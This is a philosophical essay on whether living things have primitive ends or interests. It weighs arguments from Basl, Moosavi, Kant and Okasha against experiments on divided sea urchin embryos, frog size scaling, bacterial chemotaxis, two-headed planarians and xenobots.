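Engineered organisms are derivative in both ways. Designers make them for a purpose, and we have to mention the designers' intentions to explain why the organisms' parts are as they are. Suppose scientists build a plant with exactly the structure and behaviour of a wild one. If we step on both and crush the vessels that carry their water, it is very hard to believe that we have harmed only the wild plant.

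Basl and Sandler are right that being made for a use doesn't remove an organism's interests. But this doesn't show that functional organization is enough to give something interests. The corn and the engineered plant might have interests because they are alive, or because of something else that knives lack. Basl and Sandler consider such differences and judge none of them relevant. Basl concludes that if organisms without minds have interests because of how they are organized, machines have them too.

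He accepts this result and tries to make it more believable by arguing that such interests don't matter morally. He asks us to imagine that biologists could learn something important about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them. He thinks the experiment would be permissible if it did no other harm. He reaches the same verdict about machines, and says that readers may recycle their computers "with impunity". His conclusion also counts against biocentrism, since it means that the interests of trees don't matter either.

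The example of the million trees shows at most that human curiosity outweighs the interests of trees, and those interests could still count for something. Basl also describes the last woman on Earth, who seems to have no duty to spare her remaining artifacts before she dies. Moosavi replies that this may be because artifacts have no interests. That is surely the more natural explanation, and someone who finds it obvious can reverse Basl's argument. If knives and computers have no interests, then functional organization isn't enough for having interests, and we need another reason to think that trees have them.

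McShane also makes Basl's result harder to accept by imagining a car designed with a button that makes it explode. The button's purpose is to blow up the car, so on Basl's account the explosion would be good for the car. If anything is bad for a car, she says, being blown up is. A designer can build something in order to destroy it, so a designer's purposes are a poor guide to what is good for the thing designed.

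Holm proposes using the organizational account instead and basing interests on self-maintenance. This gives the right answer about Arto, whose membrane helps to maintain Arto whether or not it has ancestors. It also excludes knives, which do nothing to maintain themselves. But a candle flame maintains itself, since its heat vaporizes more wax and draws in more oxygen. McShane reports that Holm is willing to accept that flames and hurricanes have interests, because these interests may not matter morally. She also asks why self-maintenance should be relevant at all. We don't think people who depend on others to survive are harder to harm, and if anything we think they are easier to harm.

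### Moosavi's alternative

Moosavi's objection that histories of selection and causal loops don't give us ends applies to all these versions of the argument. If we define an "end" as whatever selection favoured, a tree has ends, but we still need a reason to think that reaching them benefits the tree. If we instead use "end" only for something that it is good to reach, we need a reason to think that a history of selection provides any ends. The selected-effects account could be right about what biologists mean by "function" and her objection would still hold, provided that functions of that kind can't support a conclusion about what is good for a tree.

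She therefore starts with functions that already involve value. Bedau and Peter McLaughlin hold that a part has a function only if performing it leads to something good for someone or something. Even Larry Wright has come to accept a view of this kind. On such a view, functions don't create a good. They are evidence that something with a good is already there, much as a receipt is evidence of a sale but doesn't bring the sale about. Moosavi's version of the argument runs as follows:

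1. Living organisms are goal-directed and functionally organized.
2. Wherever there is a function, there is a beneficiary, something with a good of its own that benefits when the function succeeds.
3. At least some functions of an organism's parts don't depend on the ends or interests of anything outside the organism.
4. So the beneficiary of those functions must be the organism itself.
5. So all living organisms have a good of their own.

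This gives Taylor's word "derivative" a clearer meaning. The heart's pumping counts as an end only because it serves the ends of the animal. Its thumping serves none of them, so we don't call it a function. The functions of artifacts depend on us in the same way. A car transports people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only transport is its function, because that is what we want cars for. A single driver who uses a car to frighten cyclists doesn't change its function. But Moosavi says that if a car somehow came into existence in a world without people, it wouldn't be supposed to do anything.

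Whether an end is derivative therefore depends on whether it would still be an end if it didn't serve anyone else, not on who caused it. Farmers have bred Merino sheep for their long wool, and producing wool for textiles is a derivative end. But the sheep also has ends such as staying alive and reproducing, which would still be its ends if every farmer disappeared. The same is true of an engineered organism, even if its designers chose every gene. So Moosavi can agree with everything Basl and Sandler say about crops and synthetic organisms without saying that knives have interests.

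Moosavi's distinction also helps with a problem that McShane raises. We might say that a thing has a good of its own if some things would be good for it even if nothing else had any interests. McShane worries that this would put organisms that depend heavily on others in the same position as cars. Some soils, for example, are bad for certain trees only because they are bad for the bacteria that live among the roots and supply the trees with nitrogen. Moosavi can reply that although the tree needs the bacteria in order to grow, growing would be an end of the tree even if it didn't serve the bacteria.

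The step from 3 to 4 is weaker, because a beneficiary that isn't outside the organism could be something inside it, such as its genes. A defender can reply that genes aren't the sort of thing that can benefit, but many people would say the same of trees. Some functions also seem to benefit something outside the organism, as the worker bee's sting benefits her colony. Moosavi claims only that *some* functions have no outside beneficiary, so the bee is not a counterexample. But because of cases like hers, we need to know who benefits from a function before we can use it as evidence of an organism's interests, and premise 2 is only that someone does.

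The third premise also depends on a contrast that not everyone will accept. Moosavi supports the premise by claiming that taking humans away doesn't change our conception of a lion or a tree as goal-directed. Tugby might say the same about a thermostat, which he thinks can have a goal because of its own powers. And a critic who thinks that we project purposes onto nature will reply that she distrusts our conception of the tree to begin with.

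Moosavi says that her argument depends on the value-based view of functions, which is far from universally accepted and which she doesn't try to defend in full. We can't use the argument to determine independently which things have interests or what those interests are. It is meant to show what we are committed to if we think of organisms as functionally organized. It also doesn't establish that we have duties to trees, because having interests is at most necessary for mattering morally.

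She also concedes that the charge of circularity has some merit, since the argument begins with functions that already require a beneficiary. She replies that philosophers of biology defend the value-based view for reasons unrelated to plants' interests, and that the view leaves open who the beneficiary is. These points show that the argument isn't circular. But the case for the value-based view consists largely of examples like the stick and the crystals, and defenders of reductive accounts have replies to these.

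### From a tree's good to primitive ends

The argument can't support the claim that functions involve value, because it assumes it. A defender of primitive teleology could try to argue in the opposite direction:

1. Acid on its roots is bad for a tree.
2. Its being bad for the tree doesn't consist in any fact about selection, self-maintenance or what people want.
3. So the tree has a good, and ends, that don't consist in any descriptive fact.

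Whether the first premise supports the argument depends on what "bad for" means. Some philosophers, including Connie Rosati and Jeff Behrends, distinguish a thing's welfare from what Basl calls relative goods. Calling water good for a tree in this relative sense means only that it helps the tree reach some end, such as staying alive. If we describe that end in ordinary physical terms, botany can explain the whole fact. The weedkiller is bad for weeds in this sense because it stops them from living, whatever we feel about them. On this reading, the first premise is true but the second is false.

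A biocentrist can object that we then need a reason to measure a tree by its survival, since acid is good for a tree relative to the end of dying. A reductionist can give a reason that doesn't appeal to value. Trees heal wounds and replace lost leaves, but they don't make comparable adjustments to bring about their own death. That is a difference in goal-directed behaviour, which may be fully reducible.

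If "bad for" means more than this, a doubter can reject the first premise. McShane takes this option seriously, though she doesn't endorse it. Plants seem to do what we do, such as getting food and repairing damage, and she suggests that we may empathize with them because of a bias in favour of living things. Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false, and Kenneth Goodpaster complained that tying all interests to consciousness is parochial. But the biocentrist still needs a reason to think that trees have interests in this fuller sense. The argument from functions was supposed to provide one, but it does so only for people who already accept that functions involve value.

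Even if both premises are true, directedness may not be basic. On Moosavi's view, there are functions because there is a beneficiary. The most basic fact would then be that some things are good for the tree, and its roots would be directed toward absorbing water because absorbing water is good for it. A defender of primitive teleology could reverse this order of explanation and say that a tree's good consists in reaching ends that belong to its nature. Robin Attfield held a similar view in 1981, when he identified a plant's good with the fulfilment of its nature, and Thompson and Foot's account of natural defect is close to it. But the fact that acid is bad for trees doesn't favor either order of explanation.

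Someone who is sure that acid harms a tree in the same full sense in which it would harm a dog has a good reason to look beyond reductive accounts of function. Someone who doubts it can still say that roots are for absorbing water, meaning that selection favoured them for doing so, and can go on doing botany as before. Moosavi agrees with McLaughlin that we should judge whether nature contains irreducible value by the explanations scientists give. If biologists couldn't explain how a tree grows or heals without mentioning what is good for it, the doubter would have to reconsider. But so far they seem able to explain this by citing only what helps the tree survive and reproduce.

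## What experiments on embryos, cells and engineered organisms can show

Primitive teleology would have strong support if biologists had to cite a living thing's ends to explain how it grows, heals or finds food. Hans Driesch, a founder of experimental embryology, was convinced that they did. He had found that a single cell from a divided sea urchin embryo can grow into a whole larva, and he argued that no machine could do anything similar.

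### Driesch's divided embryos

In 1888 the German anatomist Wilhelm Roux used a hot needle to kill one cell in frog embryos that had just divided into two. The surviving cell often grew into half an embryo. Roux concluded that the first division had separated the material for the two sides of the body, and that each cell then built its own side independently.

In 1891 Driesch did a similar experiment with sea urchin embryos, whose early cells he could shake apart. Each separated cell at first formed an open half-sphere, as Roux's theory predicted. But the half-spheres soon closed, and many developed into complete larvae that differed from normal ones mainly in size. Cells from four-cell embryos could do the same. Roux had drawn the wrong conclusion from his frogs because he left the dead cell attached. In 1895 Thomas Hunt Morgan reported that a surviving frog cell could also form a whole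 embryo if he turned the egg upside down.

By the time of the lectures he published as *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908), Driesch had turned these results into an argument:

1. Each of the early cells can form a whole larva.
2. If a machine inside the embryo built the larva, each of these cells would have to contain the whole machine.
3. Nobody can divide a machine again and again and find a whole machine in every piece.
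4. So no machine inside the embryo builds the larva.

Driesch inferred that a non-mechanical factor directs development, and called it entelechy, a word from Aristotle. He thought it produced a complete animal by holding back some of the chemical reactions that could occur in the embryo and allowing others, and that it was neither a material nor a form of energy.

The third premise is true of clocks, because half a clock is not a clock. But if we break a bar magnet in two, each piece has its own north and south pole, because the poles depend on how the whole piece is magnetized. So Driesch had a good argument that embryos are not like clocks, but it doesn't rule out their being physical systems of some other sort. In 1952 Alan Turing described one such system, in which chemicals that react with one another and spread at different rates can form a pattern in initially uniform tissue.

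The second premise is also less damaging than it looks. Nearly every cell contains a full copy of the animal's DNA, and the first two divisions of a sea urchin egg run from top to bottom, like cuts through an apple, so each of the first four cells gets material from both ends.

### How a half becomes a whole

Biologists took more than a century to find out in any detail what happens in Driesch's experiment. Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*, repeated it with a Japanese species and filmed the results. At first each half develops like half an embryo. When an intact embryo has sixteen cells (eight medium-sized, four large and four small), a separated half has half as many of each. The half then flattens into a plate, the edges rise to form a cup, and the cup closes into a sphere.

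The cup closes because protein fibres contract at one end of each cell while junctions hold neighbouring cells together. More than 90 percent of untreated halves became spheres. When the researchers used a drug to stop the protein actin from forming fibres, every half stayed at the cup stage. When they reduced the amount of a protein that the junctions need, only 8 percent became spheres on time, compared with 82 percent of controls.

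Closing the cup brings the front and back ends of the embryo together, which creates a new problem. Suzuki and colleagues tracked one gene active at the front and another active at the back, and found them active almost side by side. Six hours later, the genes were active at opposite poles again. To see which end had moved, the researchers dyed cells at the original front and back. In 79 percent of the halves, the front cells ended up on the side of the body, while the back cells mostly stayed at the back. So the embryo had formed a new front. It used a chemical signal that intact embryos also use to lay out their bodies, and when the researchers blocked this signal, the dyed front cells stayed at the front.

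The ability to make a whole from a part also has limits. According to Suzuki and colleagues, comb jellies and some other animals lack it. In sea urchins, the third division, which produces eight cells, separates the top of the embryo from the bottom, and Timoshina and Zaraisky (2026) point out in *Embryonic scaling* that these halves don't develop like small whole embryos. If the material determines when a piece can form a whole, and the known reactions in that material explain how, entelechy has nothing left to explain. This is so even if, as Driesch could say, entelechy needs suitable material to work with.

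### Small frogs with the right proportions

A half-sized embryo has to make every part proportionally smaller. Frog embryos do this in nature as well as in the laboratory. Timoshina and Zaraisky report that African clawed frog embryos from a single clutch can differ in diameter by up to 38 percent, enough for one to have more than twice the volume of another, and still develop into tadpoles with normal proportions.

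Orlov, Timoshina and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized protocols for generating half-sized embryos from separated first two blastomeres*, started with 122 two-cell frog embryos and separated 80 of them into 160 single cells. Of these, 120 reached the stage at which the nervous system starts to form, 60 became tadpoles, and 14, or about 9 percent, became tadpoles with the right proportions. Damage or poor eggs may account for much of the loss, so the figure doesn't measure what undamaged cells can do. But the surroundings clearly matter. The 160 cells grew in small round wells that imitate the membrane around a frog's egg. When the researchers followed an older method and grew 164 cells on a flat layer of agar, none got as far as forming a nervous system.

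Embryos lay out much of their bodies with morphogens, substances that spread out from a source and affect cells differently at different concentrations. In the simplest case, the concentration at distance *x* from the source is

**C(x) = C₀e^(−x/λ)**

where C₀ is the concentration at the source and λ measures how far the substance spreads. Suppose that λ is 0.2 mm and that cells become one tissue where the concentration is above about 13.5 percent of C₀ and another tissue where it is below. The boundary then lies 0.4 mm from the source. In an embryo 1 mm long, that is 40 percent of the way along. If we shorten the embryo to 0.5 mm and change nothing else, the boundary is still at 0.4 mm, which is now 80 percent of the way along, and the second tissue has hardly any room. To move it back to 40 percent, λ has to fall to 0.1 mm. For a simple gradient, λ is the square root of the rate of spreading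 divided by the rate of breakdown, so the substance would have to break down four times as fast.

Frog embryos make this kind of adjustment. The side that will become the back produces a protein called Chordin, which blocks signals that make cells form belly tissue. An enzyme called Tolloid breaks Chordin down. The belly side produces another protein, Sizzled, which inhibits Tolloid and so protects Chordin. If a surgeon removes the belly half of the embryo, the remaining half has less Sizzled, so Chordin breaks down faster and doesn't extend as far from the back. Part of the remaining half can then form a new belly.

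Hidehiko Inomata and colleagues worked this out in *Scaling of Dorsal-Ventral Patterning by Embryo Size-Dependent Degradation of Spemann's Organizer Signals* (2013). In a commentary in *Development*, De Robertis and Colozza (2013) describe how Inomata's team first produced embryos with no difference between back and belly, then restored the pattern by injecting the instructions for Chordin at a single point. Injecting the instructions for Noggin, a protein that blocks the same signals but breaks down much more slowly, had a more uniform effect. Inomata and colleagues also found that half of any Chordin they injected disappeared within 30 minutes, that extra Sizzled made it last longer, and that Chordin broke down faster in back halves after they cut off the belly.

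Other researchers have since found a gene that responds to size more strongly. In half-sized frog embryos, the activity of *mmp3*, whose protein also restrains Tolloid, falls more than tenfold. When the researchers disabled the gene, embryos formed less of the tissue that becomes muscle and nerve, much as half-sized embryos do.

Nobody yet knows how the size of an embryo affects *mmp3*. Timoshina and Zaraisky suggest that cells throughout the embryo might produce a substance that escapes only through the surface. Its concentration would then be proportional to the embryo's diameter. An embryo with half the volume has 79 percent of the diameter, so the concentration would fall by only about a fifth. Something would have to amplify this into a tenfold drop in *mmp3*. They also suggest that the tighter curve of a small embryo may put more stress on its cells.

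An unexplained step in development is evidence that the embryo's end makes a difference, and so supports primitive teleology, only if there is some reason to think that no mechanism could explain it. Biologists can already describe mechanisms that might explain this one. Driesch's gap was far larger, and ordinary chemistry has filled much of it.

### Bacteria and the set level

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims in straight runs and now and then tumbles, which points it in a new random direction. It tumbles less when the concentration of food rises as it swims, so on average it moves toward the food. This movement along a chemical gradient is called chemotaxis. To keep responding to changes, the bacterium has to return to its usual rate of tumbling once the concentration stops changing, whatever the new level. Biologists call this return perfect adaptation.

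Adaptation depends on the bacterium's receptors, whose activity makes it tumble. Food lowers their activity. Small chemical tags called methyl groups, which enzymes attach to the receptors, raise it again. If *a* is the activity, a₀ is its usual level and *m* is the amount of methylation, a simple model is

**dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)**

where *k* is a positive constant. In words, methylation rises while activity is too low and falls while it is too high. The amount of methylation therefore reflects the sum of all past errors, or in mathematical terms their integral, which is why engineers call this integral feedback. At a steady state nothing is changing, so dm/dt is zero. Since *k* is not zero, a₀ − *a* must be zero, and activity is back at its usual level. The amount of food doesn't appear in the equation, so this holds for any constant amount, provided that the system settles down and the receptors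 have room for enough methyl groups.

Suppose that activity equals methylation minus the effect of food, that its usual level is 50, and that *k* is 0.1 per second. At the start there is no food and methylation is 50. We then add food with an effect of 20 and keep it constant. Activity drops to 30, and the error shrinks as 20e^(−0.1t):

| Seconds after adding food | Error | Activity | Methylation |
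|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 42.6 | 62.6 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 47.3 | 67.3 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 49.95 | 69.95 |

Not all feedback brings activity back to 50. Suppose instead that methylation is always 50 plus four times the current error. The error then settles at 4, where it equals 20 minus four times itself, and activity stays at 46. Activity can't return to 50, because without an error there would be no extra methylation. With integral feedback, the extra methylation remains after the error has gone.

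In the simplest model, the rates of two enzymes set the usual level of activity. One enzyme adds methyl groups at a constant rate *r*, and the other removes them at a rate *ba*, where *a* is the activity. Methylation stops changing when *r* equals *ba*, so the usual level is *r/b*. If the bacterium had twice as much of the first enzyme, activity would settle at a different level but would still return to it just as exactly.

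Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999 by changing the amounts of the proteins involved. They raised the enzyme that adds methyl groups up to about fifty times its normal amount. The bacteria's usual tumbling rate and adaptation time changed a great deal, but after a stimulus they still returned to the tumbling rate they had before it. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* explains that adaptation is this robust because it depends on how methyl groups are added and removed, not on the rest of the pathway.

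The equation is an idealization. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. Some systems also adapt without integral feedback, so we can't infer the mechanism from the behaviour. But the example shows that chemistry alone can return a system to a set level after any of many disturbances.

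The experiments also leave it unclear which goal the bacterium has. The feedback holds receptor activity steady, but we would normally say the bacterium is after food. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses a similar example from Larry Wright, in which plankton move up and down to stay in roughly constant light. They probably do this because it keeps them away from predators. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals that it can't use as food, if they fit its receptors. A defender of primitive teleology can say that these bacteria are failing to reach their real end, and a selected-effects theorist can say that selection favoured the behaviour because it usually led to food. Both views predict that the bacteria will swim toward the useless chemicals.

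McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, think it is a mistake to look for goals inside the bacterium, because nothing inside it contains information about where the food is. The gradient around it must therefore guide it, just as gradients across an embryo guide the cells within it. For this reason they reject the choice between mechanistic and non-mechanistic explanations, and bet that no explanation at a single level, such as chemistry, will ever replace teleology. They may be right that we need to describe both the bacterium and its surroundings. But a gradient of sugar in water is as physical as anything inside the cell, and an explanation can involve several levels without treating directedness as basic at any of them.

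### Worms with two heads

Regeneration is perhaps the most impressive example of living things reaching the same result in different ways. Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small piece, and they can shrink when starved and grow again while keeping their proportions. Timoshina and Zaraisky describe part of the mechanism, in which one signal promotes tail formation and a protein made near the head opposes it. The balance between them helps keep the brain the right size for the body. Biologists know less about how small pieces of *Hydra*, a freshwater relative of jellyfish, regain normal proportions.

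Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, studies how electrical signals between cells contribute to regeneration. In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues cut planarians into pieces and briefly treated them with a drug that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange these signals. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at both ends. When the researchers later cut these worms in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, although nobody had altered their DNA. Levin concludes that the tissue repairs itself to match a stored pattern, and that the treatment had changed that pattern.

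Levin defines a goal as a state that a system works to reach and can return to after a disturbance. This is very close to Braithwaite's definition of goal-directed behaviour, and it applies to thermostats as well as flatworms. Levin thinks only experiments can settle which systems have goals, and that we should attribute goals to cells when this helps us predict and control what they do.

The two-headed worms show how much goals in Levin's sense differ from primitive ends. A follower of Thompson and Foot would say that planarians have one head, so a worm with two is defective. But in Levin's sense, having two heads has become the worm's goal, since it regrows both when someone cuts them off. If the worm still has a natural end of having one head, its regeneration doesn't show this, so a defender of natural ends has to rely on what other planarians are like.

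### Organisms without ancestors

Levin's group has also made living things that had never existed before. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Levin and Joshua Bongard used a computer to design small bodies, then built some of them by hand from the skin and heart cells of frog embryos. The team named them xenobots, after the frog's scientific name, *Xenopus*. They could close up after a cut, and some crawled along the bottom of a dish. Later versions formed by themselves from skin cells alone and swam using cilia, tiny hairs that beat in the water.

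In 2021 the same researchers put xenobots in a dish with thousands of loose frog cells. The swimming xenobots pushed some of the cells into piles, and the larger piles grew cilia and began to swim. A C-shaped design found by the computer kept the process going longer, though still for only a few generations. By Levin's own standard, this does not yet show that the xenobots were trying to reproduce. To test that, someone would have to disrupt the piles and see whether the xenobots changed what they were doing to make new ones. If they just kept swimming and bumping into cells, reproduction would be a result of their movement rather than its goal.

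Anthrobots are similar but come from human cells. Gizem Gumuskaya, Levin and colleagues reported in 2023 that single cells from an adult's windpipe can grow into small swimming balls covered in cilia. When clusters of these balls settled on a scratch in a layer of nerve cells, the nerve cells grew back across the gap underneath. In 2025 Gumuskaya and colleagues reported that thousands of genes are more or less active in anthrobots than in the tissue they come from, and that anthrobots can repair themselves after damage.

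Selection never favoured any xenobot or anthrobot, but their cells have a very long evolutionary history. Frog embryos use the same kind of cilia to move mucus over their skin, and skin cells stick together and close wounds in ordinary frogs too. Only the arrangement of the cells is new. Levin has recently suggested a new source of ends for such organisms, namely patterns that exist independently of the physical world, somewhat as mathematical truths do. But the behaviour of cells in a new arrangement can be hard to predict, as the weather is, even if everything involved is physical.

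The experiments make it harder to hold that a cell can do only what its ancestors did in the same kind of body. They also raise the problem of Nguyen's and Holm's artificial cells again. But watching a real xenobot swim doesn't settle whether its parts have functions, or whether anything is good or bad for it.

### Ends that work through mechanisms

Defenders of primitive teleology can accept everything biologists have found about Sizzled and methyl groups and say that ends work *through* such mechanisms. They needn't follow Driesch in appealing to ends where mechanistic explanations fail. A builder's plan works through hammers and nails, and a complete description of every hammer blow would not show that there was no plan.

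This reply is consistent, though there may be problems about how a basic end could affect physical events. But we know about the builder's plan because we can ask her, look at her drawings, or remember making plans ourselves. With an embryo, we can observe only what it does. A result supports a hypothesis only if the result is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that embryos have primitive ends that work through mechanisms, and that separated sea urchin cells are 90 percent likely to form whole larvae whether or not embryos have such ends. After seeing the larvae, she should still think there is a 30 percent chance that embryos have them.

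For the same reason, the experiments don't refute primitive ends of this kind. They count only against versions that predict something different from what the mechanisms would produce. Such a version would gain some support if embryos still reached the right form after researchers had blocked every mechanism they could find, just as a widespread bias toward life would support Nagel's teleological laws. But the sea urchin halves that Suzuki and colleagues treated all remained cup-shaped without actin fibres.

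## Why it is far from obvious that living things have it

Anyone who thinks that ends work through ordinary mechanisms has to explain what the ends contribute, which is hard. Biologists need the language of purpose, but that may be no evidence about what is basic. It is also unclear where in nature ends first appear, and we may have little reason to trust our feeling that living things have them.

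### What is left for an end to do

When a heart beats, an electrical signal opens channels in the membranes of its muscle cells. Calcium flows in and triggers the release of more calcium from stores inside each cell. The calcium binds to proteins on thin filaments, exposing places where thicker filaments can attach. The thicker filaments pull, the cells shorten, and the heart squeezes out blood. This description seems to include everything needed to produce the beat, without any reference to an end.

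The causal closure of the physical is the general claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. (If chance is involved, physical causes fix the chances.) The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used closure to argue that mental states have nothing left to cause if they are distinct from physical states. A similar argument applies to primitive ends:

1. Every contraction of a heart has a sufficient physical cause.
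2. The heart's directedness toward pumping is not part of that cause and does not consist in physical facts.
3. Contractions do not regularly have two independent sufficient causes.
4. So the heart's directedness does not cause it to contract.

This shows only that primitive ends would make no difference to how hearts beat, not that hearts have no such ends. But then it is hard to see how we could have found out about them.

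One could reject the third premise and hold that a heartbeat has two causes, each sufficient on its own, just as two members of a firing squad may each fire a fatal shot. But the two shooters fire together because an officer gave them the same order, and it would be very strange if every heartbeat in history had a second sufficient cause.

Philosophers of mind have a better reply to Kim. Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but its being red still mattered, because being scarlet is just a way of being red. Someone who thinks that a heart's function consists in its present physical organization can say something similar about hearts. A defender of primitive teleology can't, because she thinks the heart's directedness is something in addition to the physical facts.

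She can instead question closure. Cooper (2017), in *Two directions for teleology*, argues that philosophers who claim only to respect science often rely on a metaphysical claim about what science could be about, and that they respect an ideal of unified science more than the sciences we have. He has a point, since no biologist has checked closure for every molecule in a living body. But there is experimental evidence for closure. In the 1890s the physiologist Max Rubner measured the heat given off by dogs in a chamber and found that it closely matched the energy from their food. This makes a vital source of energy unlikely, though it doesn't exclude something that redirects energy without adding any, as Driesch thought entelechy did.

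Strong emergence is the view that matter organized in certain ways acquires new powers, which don't follow from the laws that govern its parts elsewhere. If organisms have such powers, the first premise is false and ends may play a part in what they do. In 1925 C. D. Broad defended this kind of emergence and thought that chemical compounds might be examples, since nobody could deduce how they behave from how their elements behave separately. His hypothesis was coherent, but chemists no longer needed it after 1927, when Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain the bond between two hydrogen atoms.

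A strongly emergent end that affected the heart would make some of its molecules move differently from the way physics predicts for that arrangement of molecules. Nobody can calculate what physics predicts for a whole heart, so small differences might escape notice. But biologists can study the parts of muscle separately. In the early 1940s Albert Szent-Györgyi and his colleagues extracted the two main filament proteins from rabbit muscle and formed them into threads. The threads shortened in the dish when they added ATP, which supplies the energy for contraction. This is awkward for a view like Simpson's, on which the powers of an animal's physical parts depend on the whole animal. He can say that the proteins have new powers of their own once they leave the rabbit, but then it is a remarkable coincidence that the new powers resemble the old ones so closely.

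Even without strong emergence, an organism's organization makes a real difference to what happens. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, use the example of a cannon, whose walls channel an explosion so that it launches the ball. An organism's structures also channel energy, and some of that energy goes into rebuilding the structures. Like the cannon's walls, these structures affect what happens without interfering with the laws of physics.

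### Explaining without causing

The exclusion argument assumes that an end could matter only by being a cause. But some good explanations don't work by identifying the causes of an event. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) discusses an example that Elliott Sober took from the biologist R. A. Fisher. In many species, males and females are about equally common. Suppose a population instead has 20 males and 80 females, and they produce 160 young. Each has a father and a mother, so the males average eight offspring and the females only two. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency will spread until the sexes are about equal. If males were more common, the same reasoning would apply to daughters. This explains the equal numbers without describing how the population started or what happened to it along the way.

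Nahas defends Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda's account of purpose, on which goals explain in a non-causal way too. A mouse's route depends on its goal, since it would have taken a different route if it had been looking for water instead of cheese. The goal also shows why the route was needed. According to Nahas, this is more than an equilibrium explanation like Fisher's, because a ball in a bowl can only roll to the bottom, while a mouse on its way to cheese there may get scared and jump out.

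This is a good reply to the exclusion argument, because Nahas doesn't have to deny that physical causes produce every movement of the mouse. But it gives up the claim that would have made primitive ends worth adding. If the mouse had been looking for water, its brain would have been in a different state, and that difference would have sent it another way. Its route may depend on its goal because of how mouse brains work. Nahas says that causal relationships make teleological explanations true in a certain sense, even though the dependence on goals provides the explanation. Fisher's explanation likewise tells us something that a list of births and deaths would not, but nobody concludes that equal numbers of males and females are a basic end of nature.

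### Kant's advice to biologists

Immanuel Kant thought that we could not investigate organisms without the idea of purpose, but he denied that this entitles us to count purposes among the causes in nature. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he considers the structure of a bird. As far as mere mechanism goes, he says, nature "could have formed itself in a thousand different ways" without producing anything so well arranged for flight.

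Gambarotto and Nahas (2022) explain in *Teleology and the Organism* that Kant went beyond the old comparison between organisms and artifacts. If we found a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of an apparently deserted island, we would conclude that somebody had been there. Like an artifact, an organism has parts that seem to be there for the sake of the whole, but it must also be "cause and effect of itself." Kant's example is a tree, which produces other trees, makes itself grow, and has leaves and branches that depend on one another, whereas a watch doesn't produce other watches or repair itself.

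Kant thought human beings could make sense of a living thing only by comparing it with something that somebody intended. He therefore treated purpose as a regulative principle, one that guides research but is not a finding of it. On his view, we should study a bird on the assumption that its parts are for something, while also looking for mechanisms. Claiming that purposes are really at work would introduce a new kind of cause into natural science, which he thought we had no right to do.

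Friedrich Schelling and G. W. F. Hegel thought Kant should have gone further. Schelling held that organisms seem purposive because they are, and Gambarotto and Nahas think biologists should take this side of Kant's legacy more seriously. Kant believed that nobody would ever explain an organism mechanically, but he didn't conclude that organisms have real ends, because the limits of human understanding might be the reason. A modern defender of primitive teleology wants the stronger conclusion that organisms do have real ends, but she has a weaker premise than Kant did, since biologists have explained a great deal by natural selection and chemistry.

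### Fact, bias or useful fiction

Okasha asks whether statements that attribute goals to organisms describe objective facts, express a human bias, or are useful without being literally true. He thinks the answer varies.

The case that living things are objectively directed toward ends is weaker than it looks. A tadpole turns into a frog, a salamander regrows a leg, and a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Each reaches an end point despite disturbances, but understanding how one does so doesn't help explain the others. Okasha suggests that these processes may share only the reaction they provoke in us, since they all look like the work of someone with a goal in mind.

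He thinks the best way to defend an objective fact is to look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. A salmon might carry some record of the smell of its home stream, which would explain how it can be heading for a stream that has since dried up. But a record in the salmon's brain is part of its machinery, so this defence makes goals real without making them primitive. The defence is also hard to extend to the tadpole, because it is controversial whether genes represent the frog.

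We are sometimes mistaken about an animal's goals. Okasha reports experiments showing that *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule, rather than a plan, when they take long detours to reach their prey. The rule uses horizontal lines in the spider's field of view to determine which way it turns at each moment, and happens to lead it to the prey. The detours look planned because the spiders seem to study the ground before they set out, and reach the prey despite often losing sight of it on the way.

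If the third option is right and organisms' goals are a useful fiction, that fiction can still depend on a fact. Evolutionary biologists often say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. The bees probably have no such desire. But Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent works only if its traits have evolved to serve one overall goal, and they usually have, because its genes mostly spread or disappear together.

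The fiction fails when this unity breaks down. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that kill all their sperm that carry a Y chromosome. This is bad for the fly, which makes far fewer sperm, but good for the X chromosome. An ant infected with a certain parasite climbs to the tip of a blade of grass every evening and clamps on, which helps the parasite get into a sheep. A biologist who assumed that everything the fly or the ant did was for its own benefit would misunderstand both.

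A defender of primitive teleology can say that the parasite interferes with the usual ends that the ant's nature still has. This reply is less convincing for the fly, because the fly's own genes do the damage. To count killing sperm as a defect but not growing wings, she needs a way to tell which effects of the genes express the fly's nature. Evolutionary biologists can separate the two by asking which effects help all the fly's genes spread and which help only a few. The useful fiction therefore depends on a real pattern in nature, but biologists can describe that pattern without basic ends.

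### Real agents without primitive ends

Other philosophers and biologists think organisms are agents in a more literal sense. According to Walsh, an organism is an agent because it can pursue its goals by adjusting what it does to what its surroundings make possible. He thinks evolutionary biologists have neglected this by concentrating on genes. Jaeger (2023) argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. The organizational theorists, including Mossio and Moreno, also think organisms have their own purposes.

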